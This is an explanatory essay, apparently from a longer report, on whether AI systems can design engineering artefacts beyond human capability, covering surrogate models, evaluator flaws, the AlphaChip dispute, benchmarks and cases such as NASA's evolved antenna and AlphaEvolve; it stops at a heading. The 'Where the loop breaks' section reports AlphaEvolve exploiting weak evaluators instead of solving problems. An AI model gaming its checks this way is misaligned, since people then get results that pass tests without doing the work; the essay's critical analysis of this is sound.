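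A third program is a *surrogate model*, a trained model that quickly approximates a slow simulation. Archie's surrogate is a graph neural network, which represents a product as parts and the connections between them. Brodsky reports in *The age of physical AI* that the surrogate gives an answer in milliseconds, where a conventional simulation can take hours. Testing 10,000 candidates one after another would take more than a year at one hour each, but less than two minutes at ten milliseconds each. Archie uses the surrogate only for first estimates and still uses conventional simulators for detailed analysis.

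Eremenko told Fortune that invented designs bring Archie to "kind of a college-grad level". He expects it to learn the rest inside customers' companies, from their product records and cases where parts failed. In July 2026 P-1 AI described its training data as "semi-synthetic", which suggests that it had added some real designs to the invented ones, but the company did not say how many.

One of Sequoia's hosts asked Eremenko whether going from cooling systems to aircraft would take new research or only more data and computing power. "No research breakthroughs needed," he answered. But earlier in the conversation he had said there is a category of physical reasoning "that we don't yet know how to solve", mainly complex spatial reasoning, which he expects a coming generation of AI models of the physical world to handle. The two statements are consistent if he means that P-1 AI can wait for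 other laboratories to make the breakthroughs and then apply them. In P-1 AI's launch announcement, however, his co-founder Aleksa Gordić said that an engineering superintelligence "requires some really fundamental breakthroughs both in data and models". If the models Eremenko expects don't arrive, Archie could still become a competent designer of chillers, but its prospects of designing aircraft and starships would look much less certain.

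P-1 AI's method is also in tension with its final goal. The surrogate was trained on many designs like today's products and few unlike them, so it should be most reliable for designs similar to existing ones. Designs that people cannot produce would probably differ more from them. Gordić told Brodsky that when the company samples too far from known designs, "things start breaking apart", and added that innovation may happen there too. He may be right, but the machine needs a way to distinguish an innovation from a failure of the model.

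### How much more search buys

A fast evaluator lets a machine examine far more candidates than any team could, but the benefit grows more slowly than the number of candidates. Suppose the quality of candidates follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the machine picks the one with the highest score. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the winner's true quality is. In the last column, the evaluator makes random errors that vary as much as the true quality does.

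| Candidates | True quality of the winner, perfect evaluator | True quality of the winner, noisy evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

With a perfect evaluator, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 improves the best design by about 1.3 standard deviations. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 adds only about 1.0 more. If one standard deviation of quality were worth 2% of an engine's fuel consumption, the last 990,000 candidates would save about 2% more fuel. That could still be worth a great deal to an airline, and the computing might cost little.

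The noisy evaluator does worse because the winner is partly a good design and partly a lucky one. The best of 10,000 has a score about 5.4 standard deviations above average. When error and true quality vary equally, on average half of that excess is luck, which leaves 2.7. In general, the winner's true quality is

(quality of the winner with a perfect evaluator) / √(1 + r²)

where r is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of true quality. With r = 1, the machine gets no more from 10,000 candidates than it would from fewer than 200 with a perfect evaluator.

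Better scoring can therefore improve the result more than adding candidates. If the machine evaluates each of 10,000 designs four times and averages the results, the random error halves and the winner's true quality rises to 3.4. These 40,000 evaluations produce as good a winner as evaluating a million designs once each.

These figures describe a single round of picking from a fixed set. The loop does better because each round starts from the winners of the last, so gains accumulate. If new candidates varied around the previous winner with a quarter of the original spread, the best of 100 would add about 0.6 standard deviations each round. That rate never lasts long, because fewer changes improve a design as it gets better. Physical limits also cut off the top of the bell curve. For example, no engine can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into work.

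### Where the loop breaks

Averaging removes random errors, but it can't remove a flaw that appears every time. An evaluator with such a flaw consistently overrates some designs, and a search for high scores tends to find those designs. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit weak points in their evaluators instead of solving the problem. For example, a check that a function stays positive everywhere tested only selected points, so a function could pass and still be negative between them. The remedy was a more careful evaluator, which is easier to write in mathematics than for a simulation of turbulent air.

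Surrogate models are particularly prone to this failure. *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2021) explains that training constrains a surrogate's predictions for designs like those in its data, but does little to constrain them elsewhere. A search can easily find unfamiliar designs that the surrogate scores too highly. Yao, Gardner and colleagues write in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (2024) that a search often encounters such errors.

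Researchers have tried to make surrogates more conservative. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) describes a method that looks for designs the surrogate may be overrating and trains it to give them lower scores. If the correction is too strong, the surrogate underrates ordinary designs too. Yao and colleagues instead keep the search in regions where the surrogate is reliable. Both methods make the result more trustworthy but make it harder for a machine to propose something radically new. The alternative is to run the slow simulation on the best unfamiliar designs and retrain the surrogate on the results, which takes time but lets the search move further from known designs.

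Even with an accurate evaluator, a design can end up too narrowly suited to the tests used to develop it. Tom's Hardware reports that Frostbite did 6.02 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core on the ten tasks used to tune it, but 3.83 times as much on 15 tasks kept back until the end. The two sets of tasks differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. The lower figure is still the better guide to how the design would do on new work, which is why it's good practice to keep some tests back.

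A simulator can also be accurate about everything it includes but omit something that matters. Neema and colleagues give the example of vibration, which may become important only after the material changes. An experienced engineer knows which analyses a new design needs. But if nobody includes vibration in the evaluator, it won't penalize a part that vibrates until it breaks, and making the part lighter will seem to have no drawback.

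In photonics, Schul and colleagues report that gradient searches often produce details too small for a commercial chip factory to make, and that small variations in manufacturing can badly affect the devices. Engineers now put the factory's rules into the search. In one study that Schul and colleagues cite, 87% of devices satisfied the rules when the search began from a shape already known to work, compared with 13% from the conventional method. The improvement came from limiting the range of designs the search could explore. Engineers also score each design in three versions, one as drawn, one with slightly too much material removed, and one with slightly too little. Very small features may still change in ways that none of the three represents.

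Slow evaluation also limits the search. AlphaEvolve can run many evaluations in parallel, but each new generation has to wait for the results of the last. The adjoint method needs hundreds of simulations one after another. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand from AlphaEvolve's scope. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that much of biology and medicine lacks cheap and clear evaluators. If a laboratory can run 100 tests at a time and each takes a week, 10,000 candidates take almost two years. A surrogate can reduce the number of tests, but the laboratory still has to run enough of them to train it.

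Some requirements never reach the evaluator because nobody wrote them down. A program asked for the cheapest chiller that meets a given cooling load may put the filter where no technician can reach it. Neema and colleagues say engineering problems are often underspecified, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* notes that many details of an experiment emerge only after the work has begun. AlphaEvolve lets users add a language model to judge qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity, but someone still has to think to ask for them. For a new version of an old product, engineers can draw on decades of complaints from customers and repair crews. A starship would have no such history, so its designers would have to discover many of the requirements as they went.

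## How to test whether a design is beyond human capability

Every claim that a design is beyond human ability compares it with a *baseline*, a human or conventional design for the same task. The score of the best design found in a search doesn't by itself show how well people would have done, and a machine can easily beat a poorly chosen baseline.

The claim that a machine makes designs more cheaply than engineers do is the easiest to test. The tester gives both the same requirements, rejects any design that doesn't meet them, and adds up the costs. The machine's costs should include computing and the hours people spend preparing the problem and checking the result. A company can spread the cost of training a model over many designs, so a tool that is cheap for a chip maker producing hundreds of layouts may be expensive for one producing three.

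To show that the machine's design is better, a test has to compare it with the best design available now. In a field that improves by 2% a year, today's best design is about 22% better than the best from ten years ago, so a machine's design that beats the older one by 10% is still well behind. Both sides also need similar resources, because a machine with far more computing power than its rival may win because of that extra power. Most search methods also involve chance, so a fair test runs them several times and reports the spread of results.

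The winning design then has to meet the full set of requirements, including any that the search didn't check. Ideally engineers build both designs and measure them. If that costs too much, they can at least score both with a more accurate simulation than the one the machine used in its search. People with no stake in the result should also be able to repeat the test, which requires the data and the code.

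### The AlphaChip dispute

Researchers have argued for five years about a claim that met few of these conditions when Google made it. A chip contains large ready-made blocks, such as memories, called macros, and their placement affects the chip's speed, power use and size. In June 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that their system could place macros in under six hours. They wrote that the layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

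The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns by trial and error from a reward. It places the macros one at a time on a grid. An evaluator then estimates how much wire the layout needs, how densely the parts sit and how crowded the wiring will be. In the version that outside researchers tested, it combined them like this, with lower scores being better:

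score = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The *Nature* paper compared the results with older software and with a human expert, though Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* described the expert as "unspecified". Outsiders could not repeat the comparison because, as of November 2025, Google had still not released all the data and code.

In 2022 another group at Google reported that simulated annealing, when properly implemented, beat the new method. Simulated annealing is a search technique from the early 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer of the harmful ones over time. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, then built an open version of Google's method. According to *Communications of the ACM*, they concluded in 2023 that human experts and simulated annealing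 did better than Google's method in most of the cases they tested. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells design software, compared the two critical studies in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) and wrote that the *Nature* paper had withheld critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the 2023 study had not run their method as *Nature* described it. They said the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chips first, and had used too little computing power. They also said the group may have stopped some training runs too early and had tested the method on older chip technology.

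These were reasonable objections, and the San Diego group addressed them in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; peer-reviewed version late 2025). The group used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, doubled the suggested amount of training, ran about ten times as many data-collection jobs as before and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. After each method had placed the macros, they finished the layout with commercial software and measured the result. The table shows the results for one design, a four-core processor in an older 45-nanometre technology. Lower is better in every column.

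| Method | Score used in the search | Wiring (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total signal lateness (nanoseconds) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 11 hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 20 minutes |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | under 12 hours |

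The human expert's layout is the worst of the four by the score AlphaChip learns from, but it has the least lateness and the second-shortest wiring.

Cheng and colleagues tested nine combinations of design and technology, so their results are less likely to be a fluke than a test of one design. Simulated annealing had the best score in six of the nine, and Cadence's tool had the shortest wiring in eight. The human experts beat AlphaChip on every final measure in five of the six combinations with larger designs. AlphaChip did have better timing than simulated annealing in most of the nine. But a strong baseline already existed when Google made its claim. Cadence's tool has been on sale since 2019, two years before the *Nature* paper, and its 2019 version did about as well as the later one on the design where Cheng and colleagues compared them.

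Cheng and colleagues also checked how well the score predicts the final result, using 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, all with fairly good scores. If you pick two at random, the one with the better score has shorter wiring about 70% of the time, but less total lateness only about 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The score may still be useful for rejecting terrible layouts, but among good ones, AlphaChip was mostly optimizing a number that has little to do with timing.

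Results also varied widely between runs. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design, total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Publishing only the best run could make the method look several times better than publishing only the worst.

AlphaChip doesn't even pass the test for a cheaper design on the four-core processor. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues cite, its 64 hours of computing cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for simulated annealing. An engineer who took the full 12 hours would have to earn more than $175 an hour to cost as much.

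Google was partly right about pre-training. It made little difference on a small design, but on the four-core processor it cut the wiring from 47.8 metres to 33.2, and AlphaChip could not be trained on two of the largest designs without it. Cheng and Kahng have a stake in the dispute because they helped create RePlAce, one of the older programs that Google claimed to beat in *Nature*. They also left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement program, because they wanted to test the original claim. But they have published their scripts and test designs, and their AlphaChip runs on Google's one public example scored better than Google's own published run, so it is hard to argue that they trained it badly.

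The strongest evidence on Google's side is that it uses AlphaChip. Goldie and Mirhoseini's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) says the system's "superhuman chip layouts are used in hardware around the world". Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes papers refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips, known as TPUs, and for its Axion processors. Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that the chip company MediaTek has said it would use it too. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, and Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future of Chip Design* credits AlphaChip with cutting this stage of chip design from months to hours.

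Companies don't manufacture chips from layouts they think are bad, so this is decent evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough, and AlphaChip may well have saved Google time. But this doesn't show that its layouts are better than what Cadence's tool or a good engineer would have produced for the same chips, because nobody has published that comparison. The months are also puzzling, because Cheng's human experts took less than 12 hours per design. Google's blocks may be much harder, or the months may include other work.

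Google could settle much of this by running its best version of AlphaChip on the public designs, as the critic Patrick Madden told *Communications of the ACM*. Baxtel reports Google's statement that *Nature* investigated the paper and "found entirely in our favor", but a journal's decision to let a paper stand isn't a test of the layouts. For now, outsiders don't know how AlphaChip performs on Google's own chips, and the evidence from public designs is against the claim that it is better than people. Researchers in the field don't seem to think AI has reached expert level. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), published five years after the *Nature* paper, presents a method that learns its reward from layouts by human experts, because a hand-written score misses much of what makes a layout good.

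### Koza's criteria for human-competitive results

Long before AlphaChip, the computer scientist John Koza tried to write a general standard for such claims. Koza worked on genetic programming, which uses evolutionary search to produce programs, circuits and other designs. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, calls a machine's result "human-competitive" if it meets any one of eight criteria:

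1. It matches or improves on an invention that somebody has patented, or would qualify for a patent today.
2. It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once published as new science.
3. It equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
4. It deserves publication as new science, whether or not a machine produced it.
5. It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better over time.
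6. It equals or beats something that people considered an achievement when it was first discovered.
7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
8. It wins a regulated competition against people or their programs, or holds its own in one.

Genetic Programming Inc.'s *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* explains the sound principle behind the list, which is that a result must earn the rating regardless of how it was produced. A mediocre design doesn't qualify merely because a computer made it. Koza counted 76 results that qualified, in fields from antennas to quantum computing.

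These criteria set a much lower bar than "beyond human". In 1996 Koza's group evolved a type of electrical filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917. The result is impressive evidence that a search can reinvent a design, but it came 79 years after the patent. Another entry is a robot-football program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. It held its own, as the eighth criterion requires, but about half its rivals did better.

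The Humies, an annual prize for human-competitive results from evolutionary search, used Koza's eight criteria until 2026 and then cut them to four. According to the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present*, a result now has to be patentable today, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, beat the most recent human solution to a hard problem, or win a regulated competition. Matching an old patent or finishing mid-table in a competition no longer counts. But a result still has to meet only one criterion, and the patent and journal criteria don't require a design to beat the best alternative. A pump can be new, useful and not obvious, as patent offices require, and still be worse than one already on sale. None of the criteria covers the cost of producing the result.

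### Exams and benchmarks for engineering AI

Neema and colleagues propose testing the designer, rather than individual results as Koza's criteria do, by asking an AI system increasingly difficult engineering questions. Their framework adapts Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to classify what students can do. Neema and colleagues, who include Eremenko and Gordić, all work at P-1 AI, so the company building Archie also wrote this test. The examples below all concern drones.

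| Level | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Give the equation for a propeller's thrust | Automatically |
| Understand | Find the propeller's size in a design | Automatically |
| Apply | Calculate the extra thrust from a 20-inch propeller in place of an 18-inch one | Automatically |
| Analyse | Explain why a 12 kg drone can't take off at a given motor speed | Simulate the proposed repair |
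| Create | Design a drone that carries 6 kg and hovers for at least 12 minutes | Check the requirements, with simulation |
| Reflect | Work out which of your assumptions made a drone climb badly at altitude | Expert review, perhaps with an AI judge |

The third question has a definite answer. Thrust rises with the fourth power of the diameter, so the larger propeller gives (20/18)⁴ ≈ 1.52 times as much, or 52% more. The "Create" question is harder to mark, as its model answer shows. The answer has a 12 amp-hour battery, four motors that each draw 19 to 21 amps at the thrust needed to hover, and an estimated flight time of 12 to 14 minutes. But four motors at 19 amps draw 76 amps, which would empty the battery in about nine and a half minutes, so the design fails the model answer's own requirement. A marker who compared other answers with it could reward a drone that comes down too early.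 A simple simulation would catch the mistake, which supports Neema and colleagues' recommendation to use simulation at this level.

The top of the scale is the larger problem for claims about superhuman design. Neema and colleagues describe the abilities at the "Reflect" level as hallmarks of expert human engineers, so an AI system as good as an expert and one that was far better would both get full marks. The "Create" level could go higher if examiners compared each answer with the best known human design and gave credit for how much better it was. Neema and colleagues suggest a similar test, checking whether one design beats another on some measures without being worse on any. But they say that automatically scoring creativity and novelty remains unsolved.

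Published benchmarks differ in whether they test a design or an answer. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduces EngDesign, which gives language models design problems from several branches of engineering and evaluates the designs they produce. *EngiBench* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, is closer to a written exam. Its problems come from existing benchmarks, academic competitions and teaching materials. For the open-ended problems, volunteers wrote reference solutions, and people and language models marked the answers against a list of criteria. A separate benchmark by Felten and colleagues, also called EngiBench, supplies design problems with simulators that score the designs.

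A perfect score on competition and textbook problems would show that a model can solve problems people have already solved, and the volunteers' solutions are not the best the profession can do. A high score on EngDesign would be better evidence because a design has to perform a function, but it would show only that the designs met their requirements. It could support a claim that AI makes design cheaper if the researchers also recorded what engineers would have charged for the same work. Neither kind of score can show that a design beats the best human one unless the benchmark uses that human design as its baseline.

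### Designs that people could never have produced

An experiment can show that certain people, with certain tools and a certain amount of time, did not produce a design, but it cannot show directly that people could never have produced it. To be testable, a claim that a design is beyond human capability must therefore specify how many people, how much time and which tools. For example, it might mean that a hundred engineers could not produce the design in ten years with the best software on sale in 2026.

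The most direct test would be to give the requirements to strong teams, hide the machine's design from them and see whether any of them can match it. Even if ten teams all failed, that would be weaker evidence than it seems. If each had a one-in-four chance of success, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time, so ten failures only just rule out a chance that high. Thirty failures would lower the highest plausible chance to about one in ten, but a test that size would be too expensive for something like a jet engine, which could take each team ten years to design.

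An easier version of the same test uses the historical record. If many well-funded groups have competed for decades on a published measure and their progress has nearly stopped, people were unlikely to have soon matched a large improvement made by a machine. Koza's fifth criterion is based on this kind of record. A machine's success is much weaker evidence where few people have tried, as on the neglected mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues thought suited AlphaEvolve best.

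Researchers can also give ordinary software the same computing budget as the AI. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing this way, and its layouts, whatever their quality, were clearly not out of reach. If the ordinary software falls short, researchers may be able to estimate how much more computing it would need. With the bell curve from the previous section, matching a design three standard deviations better than the best of a million candidates would take about 400 trillion random picks. At one second each, that is almost 13 million years on one computer. This shows only that random picking is hopeless. A cleverer method, such as the adjoint method in photonics, might need only a few hundred steps, so a huge number of possible designs is poor evidence that people couldn't find the good ones.

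Whether experts can understand a design is an unreliable test of whether they could have produced it. Evolutionary search can produce a tangled circuit that nobody can follow and that performs worse than a textbook one. Engineers may also understand a brilliant design within an afternoon of seeing it, but that doesn't mean they would ever have thought of it.

It may be possible to judge a design's effect on the pace of progress without settling whether humans could ever have produced it. A much better design can put a slow-moving field decades ahead of schedule even if engineers would eventually have produced it themselves, and people can measure how much better it is.

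## What AI-designed artefacts have achieved so far

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites carrying an antenna shaped like a bent paper clip. An evolutionary search produced the shape, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who ran the search, say it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. It is still one of the better-documented cases of a machine-generated design outperforming a human one, because engineers built an antenna from each design and tested both on the same mock-up of the satellite.

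### Antennas and radio chips

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission needed an antenna that weighed less than 165 grams, fitted inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and worked well over a broad range of angles. A computer search represented each candidate as a list of building instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle, and a simulation scored the resulting antenna. The mission managers had also hired a contractor, who designed a conventional helical antenna.

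Each satellite had room for two antennas, one on top and one underneath. Efficiency was 38% with two of the contractor's antennas, 80% with one of the contractor's and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, compared with about five for the contractor's. When NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit and changed the requirements, Linden and colleagues adjusted the search and had a new prototype within a month.

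On these figures the evolved antenna was both cheaper and better. But the baseline was one contractor's antenna, which may not have been the best that people could design, and the comparison comes from the team that produced the evolved one. Linden and colleagues also write that the mission flew the evolved antenna as "one of its antennas", so the satellites may have achieved something closer to 80% than 93%. The result was probably not luck. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA document, the team used two evolutionary programs that described antennas differently, and both produced designs that met the original requirements.

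People also did some of the designing. After the change of orbit, the team switched from four arms to one, because a symmetrical four-armed antenna has a blind spot directly overhead. They also ruled out branching wires, which had proved hard to make precisely. Linden and colleagues thought an expert would have been unlikely to draw the final shape. An expert might still have matched its performance with a different shape.

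Emir Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, applied a similar idea to radio chips in a paper in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. These chips contain flat metal structures that guide high-frequency signals between circuits. Engineers normally pick a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. The Princeton group let the metal take almost any pattern and trained a surrogate model to predict how a pattern would behave, so a search could produce a structure in minutes. They had chips made from some of the designs and measured them. Many of the patterns look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. People still have to correct some of the tool's mistakes.

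The Princeton work is good evidence that a machine can design such parts more quickly, but weaker evidence that the parts beat the best human designs, because the group chose the comparisons and made the measurements itself. Its method is an example of surrogate-based design. *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components*, a 2026 review, found that engineers had used surrogates mostly for antennas and filters, where each simulation is slow and a design takes many rounds.

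### Gravitational-wave detectors on paper

Colliding black holes send out gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States detects them by sending laser light down two arms, each four kilometres long, and comparing the beams when they return. Physicists decided where to put its mirrors, beam splitters and lasers. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, journal version 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari let a program called Urania choose a detector's layout.

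Krenn and colleagues built a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that can each vary from almost transparent to almost fully reflective, so that the program could use gradients. Making a mirror transparent effectively removes it, so the program can change the layout by adjusting numbers (463 in the largest grid). The searches took roughly 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on one processor.

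The baseline, LIGO Voyager, was strong. It is a planned upgrade that physicists designed, and Krenn and colleagues retuned more than 50 of its variables for each astronomical target. Because Voyager already had the best settings they could find, a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. The table shows the largest improvement in sensitivity for each target.

| Target | Compared with Voyager as planned | Compared with Voyager retuned for the target |
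|---|---|---|
| All-purpose detector | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Neutron stars just after they merge | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

For the earliest black holes, most of the apparent advantage disappears once Voyager has the right settings. The figures are also peak values. Averaged over the relevant frequencies, the gain is 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for merged neutron stars.

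A modest gain in sensitivity can greatly increase the number of events astronomers observe. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect events 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it covers 4.1³ ≈ 69 times the volume of space and should observe about that many times more events. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's research group, puts the increase at about 50 times. Krenn and colleagues also made a simpler version of this layout that people could understand, but it was half as sensitive. If that loss applies across the whole frequency range, the gain falls to about nine times as many events.

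Nobody has built any of these detectors, and Voyager is also only a plan. The main comparison includes quantum noise and laser noise, but not the noise from heat moving the mirror coatings. Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for their simplified layouts and found it "unacceptably high" in those with very short light paths, so they searched again with a minimum path of five metres instead of ten centimetres. Even then, the all-purpose detector needs better coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies.

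Other problems could appear during construction. Some layouts send powerful light between ten-gram mirrors, which are hard to keep cool. Others need two lasers to stay synchronised more precisely than may be possible today, although splitting the light of one laser might work instead. Caltech Experimental Gravity notes that some beam splitters would have to match their specified reflectivity to within about 0.1%, and that the model doesn't yet include the noise from keeping the mirrors aligned. It is optimistic that operators could retune a finished detector to compensate for many small errors.

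The group calls the discoveries "superhuman" and says that in 60 years people explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts. With so few explored, physicists seem to have barely searched, so it is hard to say what they could have found if they had tried. Urania's main search routine also dates from 1970. The missing piece was the adjustable grid, which was a human idea.

Krenn's team has figured out how several of the layouts work. One feeds laser light in from the far ends of the two arms, whereas LIGO splits a single beam where the arms meet. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes many of the other tricks as "still completely alien" to the researchers. The follow-up work is also computational. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn present a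 simulator built for faster searches and propose detector design as a test problem for algorithms.

### AlphaEvolve's algorithms and circuits

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, a calculation on grids of numbers that computer graphics and AI use constantly. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the usual way takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

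Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but nobody could apply them repeatedly to larger matrices, where the reductions add up. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds of the new method use (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88 times as many multiplications as Strassen's method, or about 12% fewer, though additions and moving data often affect a computer's speed as much.

Anybody can check the algebra, so readers don't have to trust Google that the result is correct. Within about a month, Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, had converted the method to one that needs only ordinary fractions. Strassen's record of 49 multiplications had stood for 56 years on a famous problem, so the reduction to 48 is the strongest candidate so far for a design that people would not have found soon.

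AlphaEvolve set records for 14 matrix sizes in all, with savings of 1.3% to 4.5%. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices it only matched the best known results. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, often by very little. For example, it raised the record for how many spheres can fit around a central sphere in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Other search systems have since caught up on some problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

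The results that Google uses in its own business are harder to check. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and by May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. If Google's measurements are right, these designs are better than the ones they replaced. Google has a strong incentive to measure its computing costs accurately, but it chooses which results to publish.

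AlphaEvolve, which relies on general-purpose language models, has also changed hardware. In 2025 it proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips. Engineers verified that the circuit still gave the right answers and added the change to the plans for an upcoming chip. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues quote Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon of the next TPUs. If Dean meant the same change, the earlier description makes it sound much more ordinary. Neither account includes figures for the space or power saved.

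The update includes larger improvements in other areas. Google used AlphaEvolve to design quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) and reports that they had ten times less error than conventionally optimised ones. It used them to run molecular simulations on its Willow processor. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage in two days, work that had previously taken people months. The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to find delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year.

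None of these comparisons comes from an independent test, and the quoted two days don't show how long people spent preparing the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts needed many months to work out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Independent evidence should become easier to get, because AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google.

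By 2026, general-purpose models had made only small changes to the hardware in real products, such as changing one circuit in a chip, which is far short of designing the whole chip. The agent-designed Frostbite processor is a more ambitious design, but its reported results come from simulation.

### Designed proteins, antibodies and enzymes

Biologists can test a protein soon after it is designed, because a laboratory can make dozens of candidates at once. They are often looking for a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cell. Researchers usually judge a design method by the share of tested designs that bind.

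The share of AI-designed proteins that bind their targets has risen sharply. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, 19% of the designs from RFdiffusion, a generative model from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, bound their targets, roughly 100 times the rate of earlier software. In tests reported in 2025, BindCraft, an open-source program that uses Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold2, achieved rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

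These rates determine how much laboratory work a designer needs. If each design has an independent chance p of binding, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a success rate of 0.2%, about what the older software achieved, this comes to roughly 1,500 tests, compared with about 15 at 19%. A small laboratory can run 15 tests, so many more people can now attempt the work. The research groups used different targets and sometimes defined success differently, so the rates don't form a precise trend, but those differences can't easily explain a hundredfold change.

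Antibodies are harder to design because they attach to their targets with long, flexible loops. In 2025 the start-up Chai Discovery reported that, in its own tests, 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound their targets. It tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one binder for half of them. If every design had the same 16% chance, 20 tests would find a binder for about 97% of targets. The model must therefore do very well on some targets and fail on others, so the average is a poor guide to how it will do on a new one. Baker's laboratory used electron microscopy to show that some of the antibodies it designed attached in the intended position, but many bound only weakly before further laboratory work.

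An enzyme has to speed up a chemical reaction as well as attach to a molecule. In 2025 Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported in *Nature* on computer-designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a common test reaction. One design was about 100 times as efficient as earlier computational designs, and a further change brought it to about 30 reactions a second, comparable with natural enzymes. The best enzyme that people had already made for this reaction, described in 2013, managed about 700 a second. Researchers had started from a computational design and improved it through many rounds of mutation and testing.

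The baseline matters just as much for binders. Few people, if any, could write out a working binder one amino acid at a time, but biologists have long obtained antibodies without designing each one, by immunising animals or screening enormous collections of natural variants. The published success rates show that machines can make binders more cheaply than these methods, but not that the binders are better or that people could not have obtained them another way.

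### GNoME's crystals

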